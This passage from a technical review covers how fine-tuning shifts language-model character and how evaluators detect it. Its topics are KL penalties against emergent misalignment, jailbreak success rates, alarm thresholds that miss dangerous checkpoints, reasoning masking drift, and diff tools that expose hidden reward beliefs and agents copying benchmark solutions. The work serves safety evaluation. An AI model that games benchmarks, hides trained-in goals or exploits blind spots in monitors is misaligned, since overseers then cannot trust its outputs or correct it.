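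In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmless questions about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared six training objectives, keeping the data and the LoRA set-up the same. They measured character with questionnaires on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, models endorsed these traits clearly more often under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and inoculation prompting. Direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model won't pick it up elsewhere. Models trained with a KL penalty or with ORPO, another method that learns from pairs of answers, showed no statistically significant drift at any training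 length, though a small change could still have gone undetected.

The penalty reduced how much the models learned, and its effect on safety was mixed. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested the models with five jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and report that the KL penalty slowed the growth in vulnerability as training went on. But for the Llama model trained on maths, the jailbreaks' average success rate over all training lengths was 11.5% with the penalty, the highest of the six objectives, compared with 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, the objectives hardly differed. Keeping a model's answers to a personality questionnaire stable evidently does not guarantee that its refusals are equally stable.

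The effect of a KL penalty is much clearer for emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets and compared several defences, including a KL penalty computed on the training data and a feature-distance penalty. The feature-distance penalty adds the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer to the training loss. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

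| Training data | No penalty | KL penalty | Feature-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 |

The KL penalty cut misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset. On a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the reductions ranged from 86% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the effect is large and consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

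The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of five strengths, although the strongest was 100 times the weakest. It also left the harmful behaviour on the training subject unchanged. This suggests that it was too weak to restrain the model, so the result is poor evidence of what a stricter limit on activations would do. But Lu and colleagues held activation drift roughly constant, and the model still became harmful.

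The KL penalty can reduce how well a model learns a new task, and the size of the effect depends on the task. In Kaczér and colleagues' synthetic arithmetic task, the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model got 30% to 38% of these problems right without the penalty and at most 1% with it. When they trained a smaller model on ordinary maths by reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with a moderate one, and 61.3% with one ten times as strong, which was below the 66.3% it had scored before training. But on questions in Faroese, which the model could barely handle before training, the penalty did no harm and may have helped slightly (44.6% against 41.6%).

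The strength of the penalty sets the trade-off. The next table gives results for training on bad medical advice. The last column shows how well the model learned its training data, although learning it is undesirable in this case.

| Strength of KL penalty | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
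| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |

A weak penalty halved the general misalignment without affecting what the model learned about medicine. This fits the finding in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a KL penalty can lead training to a narrow solution instead of a general one. Stronger penalties increasingly blocked the medical training as well.

Limiting drift works well even though drift size is an unreliable alarm. An alarm has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, so it fails where the two groups drift by similar amounts. A penalty on drift can work without making that distinction because it discourages every change, and a broad change of character usually requires the model to depart from the reference model on many prompts. Similarly, speed limits prevent crashes even though a driver's speed is a poor guide to who will crash on a given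 day, since most fast drivers get home safely.

The overlap between harmless and dangerous drift causes problems for a penalty as well as for an alarm. An alarm gives false positives on harmless models that drift a long way, while a penalty keeps the model from learning harmless tasks that require that much drift, such as the swapped arithmetic. The success of KL penalties is therefore no evidence that a KL threshold would detect misalignment accurately.

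Limiting drift is one way to prevent emergent misalignment, but there are others. Kaczér and colleagues also added 5% more training examples, all of them harmless. They chose examples whose answers had a much lower probability under several deliberately misaligned models than under the original model, and left out refusals. This reduced emergent misalignment in the smaller model by about 94% on average, and the model still learned the swapped arithmetic as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

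## Setting an alarm threshold and following up an alarm

An evaluator needs a point of comparison to interpret a drift number. The typical length of an activation varied by a factor of about 80 across the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, so uncorrected drift numbers can't be compared directly between models. Even after correcting for this, an evaluator has to measure separately how much drift is normal for a harmless fine-tune.

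### Building a scale

Kaplan faced the same problem with trait tests and adapted the method laboratories use to check scales. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs one object twice, weighs some known masses, and works out the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan's instrument measures named traits, but the same steps work for measures of overall drift.

The instrument tests self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't need), acceptance of oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. Kaplan applied it to Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and to Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The score is the percentage of answers that count as aligned.

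In the null test, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice, so the true difference was always zero. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

To check a drift measure, the evaluator can run the reference model in place of the fine-tuned one. The exact KL divergence should then be zero, and any other value points to a difference in software, number format or chat template. Repeating the measurement on the fine-tuned model with new prompts and responses shows how much it varies by chance. Kaplan's scores for the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is safer to run both models on the same server.

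Training also adds variation. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a new random seed and took internal readings along the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues. On some traits the readings differed between seeds by about 20% of the harmful data's full effect, while a new sample of test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. An error bar based only on prompt sampling would therefore be much too narrow.

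The calibration references are fine-tunes with a fixed share of harmful data. Kaplan took 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and replaced between 1% and 100% of the answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions, amount of training and settings stayed the same, so the version with no harmful answers is a matched benign control. The table shows how far Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking moved, as a percentage of the difference between the fully harmful version and the control.

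| Source of the change | Movement of the reading |
|---|---|
| New sample of test prompts | 1–3% |
| New training seed | 16% |
| 25% harmful answers | 20% |
| 50% harmful answers | 49% |
| 75% harmful answers | 71% |
| 90% harmful answers | 94% |
| 100% harmful answers | 100% |
| Correct answers only, compared with the unmodified model | about 200% |

The control matters because training on correct advice moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did (last row), although it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. The reading for 25% is barely above the one for a new seed, so a single training run could not reliably reveal a dose that small.

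A benign control may itself be unsafe, however. After training on correct advice, Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than before, and Qwen with reasoning off refused 31 points fewer. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, but the results fit earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. An evaluator who compared a new model only with its control would miss this drop in refusals, so the panel should also include the comparison with the reference model.

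Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a standard test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2% to 16% from the language model that scored the answers, so adding questions would help more than finding a better scoring model. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

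The same rule applies to drift. Suppose the KL divergence varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The difference between two single fine-tunes then has a standard error of 0.2 × √2 = 0.28 nats, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.79 nats. With four runs of each, the smallest detectable difference falls to 0.40 nats.

### Choosing the threshold

A simple threshold is the largest drift among several benign controls. If a new fine-tune is harmless and otherwise similar to n controls, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have drifted furthest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 17% with five controls and 5% with 19. Training 19 controls is expensive, but developers who often fine-tune the same model can reuse them.

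This threshold limits false alarms, but the evaluator can't tell from the controls alone how many dangerous models it would miss. Estimating that requires measuring drift in models trained on different doses of harmful data. If a model trained on 50% harmful data drifts no further than the controls, any threshold on that measure that detects it will also flag some controls.

Nghiem and colleagues found that their trait monitor missed far more dangerous checkpoints when the calibration set contained few or none. They first calibrated it without any harmful-advice datasets and tested it on those datasets, where it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data from the calibration set, it missed 68%. It missed every dangerous checkpoint from Llama, which had only three dangerous checkpoints left for calibration, and from Qwen and Gemma, which had none.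 Mistral still had 65, and the monitor missed 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints.

The failure was inevitable for Qwen and Gemma. A random forest predicts by averaging the misalignment rates it was fitted to, so it cannot predict a rate above 6% if none of those rates exceeds 6%. An alarm based on overall drift would fail for the same reason if the evaluator fitted it this way.

A threshold also doesn't transfer well between setups. When Nghiem and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the prompts that define their trait directions, the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well as before, but the miss rate at the old threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Setting a new threshold lowered it to 4.6%. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating it on the larger model cut the miss rate to 16.4%. Evaluators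 should set a new threshold whenever they change the model, the training method or the way they measure drift.

### An overall score that stayed flat

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions covering seven traits. After training on harmful advice, Qwen's overall score fell by only 2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Its score for accepting oversight fell by about 16 points, although that result was borderline.

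With about 25 prompts per trait, the run could detect only large changes, but it still shows that averaging can hide a change even in a trait the panel covers. Evaluators should report each trait separately, even if they also use a drift measure.

### Reasoning can hide a change

The main experiments measured how much reasoning reduced the effect of harmful training on Qwen's answers. The next table shows the change in Qwen's self-interest score, in percentage points relative to the benign control, alongside the internal power-seeking reading.

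| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Answers, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading, share of full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, the interval with reasoning on excluded a change of more than about 3 points, but the same model's answers changed by 30 points with reasoning off.

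In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, a short stretch of reasoning, at most 256 tokens, reduced the drop in the self-interest score from 21 points to 5. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, so the improvement did not come from the model hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to reduce the drop, though the effect was smaller and less certain.

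Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Both explanations fit the data, and fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help test the first. The results come from one 9-billion-parameter model, mostly with one training run per dose, so it is unclear how far larger models behave the same way.

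Kaplan did not measure KL divergence, but output drift is computed from the same kind of responses and could be just as misleading. An evaluator should measure it with reasoning off as well as on. With reasoning on, the evaluator should measure drift separately for the reasoning and the answer. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, and drift per token is the same in both, the answer contributes less than 5% of the response's total KL.

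The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering, but the benign control did so at least once on 30% of the prompts and the fully harmful version on 40%. Kaplan discarded these unfinished replies and asked again. Later results suggest that this hid some of the change, because the longest reasoning seemed to precede worse answers. The number of unfinished replies is itself a crude drift measure, though it hardly distinguishes harmful training from harmless training.

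### Splitting drift into the panel and the rest

An evaluator with access to activations can check how much of a shift the panel already accounts for. The following split uses ordinary linear algebra, but it has not been tested and its error rates are unknown.

Let d be the mean activation shift at one layer, and let the columns of T be the directions for the panel's traits, each with length 1. The part of d that lies along the panel is

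p = T(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀd,

and the remainder is r = d − p. The two are at right angles, so ‖d‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖r‖².

The matrix TᵀT corrects for overlap between traits. The directions that Nghiem and colleagues extracted overlap a good deal, with cosine similarities as large as 0.66 in absolute value, so adding up the squared movement along each direction would count the shared part twice.

Suppose a model has three neurons, the panel has the trait directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the shift is (3, 4, 12), with length 13. The shift moves 3 along the first direction and 5 along the second, and the squares of these movements add up to 34. The formula gives p = (3, 4, 0), whose squared length is 25. Since p is 5 times the second direction, the apparent movement on the first trait comes entirely from its overlap with the second. The remainder is (0, 0, 12), with squared length 144. The squared lengths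 of p and the remainder add up to 169, the squared length of the shift.

The remainder holds 85% of the squared length here, and it will usually hold more in a real model. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction would have on average only 7/4,096, or 0.17%, of its squared length along the panel's seven directions. A remainder close to 100% is therefore a warning sign only if it is unusual compared with the benign controls.

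The evaluator should subtract the control's remainder from the fine-tuned model's and measure the length of the difference, because comparing only the lengths of the two remainders ignores their directions. If the control's remainder were (0, 0, 11), nearly all of the remainder in the example would be ordinary. In a larger model, a control's remainder could also have length 11 but be perpendicular to the fine-tuned model's, and the difference would then have length √(12² + 11²) = 16.3.

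Even an unusual remainder may only reflect style or subject matter. A model that has learned to write shorter answers, use a new format or discuss cake recipes will move along directions that no character panel contains. Adding directions for formality, verbosity and other aspects of style to T can remove some of this movement, but there is no complete list of styles either. The remainder can also include part of a change in a listed trait if the trait's direction is inaccurate. Since d is a mean, the split misses shifts that cancel out across prompts unless the evaluator repeats it for each prompt.

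### Acting on the panel and the drift together

The table assumes that the evaluator has run the panel and measured drift under the same settings, with reasoning both on and off.

| | Drift within the range of the controls | Drift above the range |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel shows no change** | Release if other checks pass, and report the smallest change each test could have detected | Pause the release, rule out technical causes, and look for an unlisted change |
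| **Panel shows a change** | Repeat the affected test, and treat a confirmed change as real | Treat the panel result as a failure, and check for further changes outside the panel |

When neither check finds anything, the result is only as reliable as the prompts and settings used. The evaluator should still look at the highest-drift prompts and at each prompt group separately, because an average can hide a targeted shift.

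The backstop is meant for cases where overall drift is high but the trait panel shows little change. These alarms will often be false, particularly where dangerous fine-tunes are rare, so it makes sense to start with the simplest checks. Comparing the reference model with itself can expose a formatting or software fault, and retraining with a different seed shows whether the drift was a fluke. If the drift persists, the evaluator can run the panel on prompts that resemble the training data and then use the methods below to find out what changed.

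When the panel shows a change but overall drift is low, the evaluator should rely on the panel, because a targeted shift can leave overall drift in its normal range. The evaluator should still repeat the test with new samples and, if possible, new questions, since a panel of 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false positive on average.

If both checks raise an alarm, the evaluator has little reason to debate the threshold. Fine-tuning again without the questionable part of the training data would show whether that part was responsible. The named trait may be only one of several that changed, so the evaluator should still examine the remaining drift.

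### Reading the change from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrow fine-tune often leaves a readable mark even on text that has nothing to do with its training data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both models and average the activation shift at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
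2. Turn each average into words by inserting it into a model that is processing a simple repetition prompt, and record which tokens the model predicts.
3. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, which exaggerates whatever the training added.
4. Give the results to a language-model agent, which proposes an explanation and tests it by questioning both models.

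For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases with five questions. The best agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases with 50 questions.

These figures are weaker evidence that the agent can find a change of character. For the misaligned models, the agent was counted as successful if it named the subject of the training or noticed bad advice, and a developer already knows the subject. It reached the second-highest grade or better, which required more specific findings, for only 30% of the models. The results also confirm that much of an activation shift, and so much of the remainder, can simply reflect the subject matter of the training.

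The mark seems to be a form of overfitting. When the researchers removed its direction from the activations, the models predicted their training data less well, but two of the three predicted unrelated text better. Mixing unrelated data into the training data weakened the mark, and the agent generally failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts. Broad chat training left little or no mark. Finding no mark is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on varied data is unchanged.

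*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' output scores. At each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 web texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. When unrelated data was mixed with the training data, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part training data.

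Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what earns high scores in training, and then to hide them. The top tokens pointed to about a third of these beliefs. For example, the token "chocolate" pointed to the belief that recipes score better when they include chocolate. But they could check the tokens against the list of beliefs, and an evaluator who saw only "chocolate" would have much more work to do. The results also depended on the choice of text. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

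Published success rates don't show which method of this kind is best, because the methods have been tested on different things. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, researchers have tested weight-based methods on individual inputs that trigger a backdoor, but they have tested the Activation Difference Lens on whole models with narrow training.

### Delta-Crosscoder

A crosscoder breaks down the activations of two models into a shared dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Every feature has one direction in each model. If that direction is much longer in one model, that model probably relies on the feature more. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the changes made by narrow fine-tuning, because they can use only a few features at a time and gain more accuracy by describing what the models have in common.

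Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) changed the training in *Delta-Crosscoder* to favour differences between the models. They set aside 80% of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and added a penalty for failing to reproduce the activation shift with those features alone. The training text included 200,000 general prompts. Each model answered half of them, and both models processed all the answers.

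The evaluator then ranks the unshared features by how unequal their two directions are and examines the top three. The texts that most strongly activate a feature suggest what it stands for. Adding or subtracting its direction while a model writes shows whether the feature affects behaviour.

The method found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models tested, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. In the models with emergent misalignment, it found two features. One could increase or reduce harmful answers. The other controlled refusals, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful requests. The second feature is an especially useful finding because the subject of the training data would not suggest a change in refusals.

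Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Their score compares the lengths of the two directions and is 0.5 when they are equal. Every unshared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but a harmless fine-tune would be a harder test because it would produce real differences in style and subject. The 0% false positive rate they report is actually a miss rate, because it counts models for which the method found nothing useful.

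The evidence is also limited to ten narrowly trained models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the effects were weak for a model that had picked up a liking for cats from number sequences. The crosscoder's training text normally included the fine-tuning data, although leaving it out reportedly made little difference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how researchers trained the dictionary. A feature is therefore only a lead until adding or subtracting it changes the model's behavior.

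### Comparing behaviour with Hodoscope

Neither internal access nor a list of traits is necessary for the method that Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe in *Hodoscope*. It compares what AI agents do, using records of their actions such as commands and file edits. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out details of the particular task. The software turns the summaries into points on a map, where similar actions lie close together. For each group of records g, it then computes

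difference at a point = density of group g − average density of the other groups.

A person reviews actions from the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether they are a problem.

In three tests, reviewers following the suggested order would on average have reached a confirmed case of cheating within the first four actions. Reviewing in random order would have taken 6 to 23 times as long. The tool also exposed a previously unknown flaw in a coding benchmark called Commit0 that let agents copy the original solution from the project's history. After the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

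Zhong and colleagues compared different models or different tasks, not a model before and after fine-tuning. An evaluator could use the reference model, the benign control and the new fine-tune as the three groups, which should make it easier to ignore changes that harmless training also causes. The method would still miss behaviour that occurs in too few records to form a visible cluster, and behaviour that is equally common in every group. Many of the differences it finds will be harmless changes in working style.

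### Turning a finding into a test

Once the evaluator suspects a specific change, such as "refuses less often" or "copies solutions", the next step is to write a test for it and add it to the panel. Concrete examples of the behavior can help some judge models but not others. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a judge's instructions, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

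The test needs new questions, because a trait that stands out in a search is likely to look worse than it is. Kaplan wrote new questions for self-interest after the preliminary run, and the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12. The evaluator should run the new test twice on each of the three models (the reference model, the benign control and the fine-tuned model) and keep all the replies so that a better judge can score them later.
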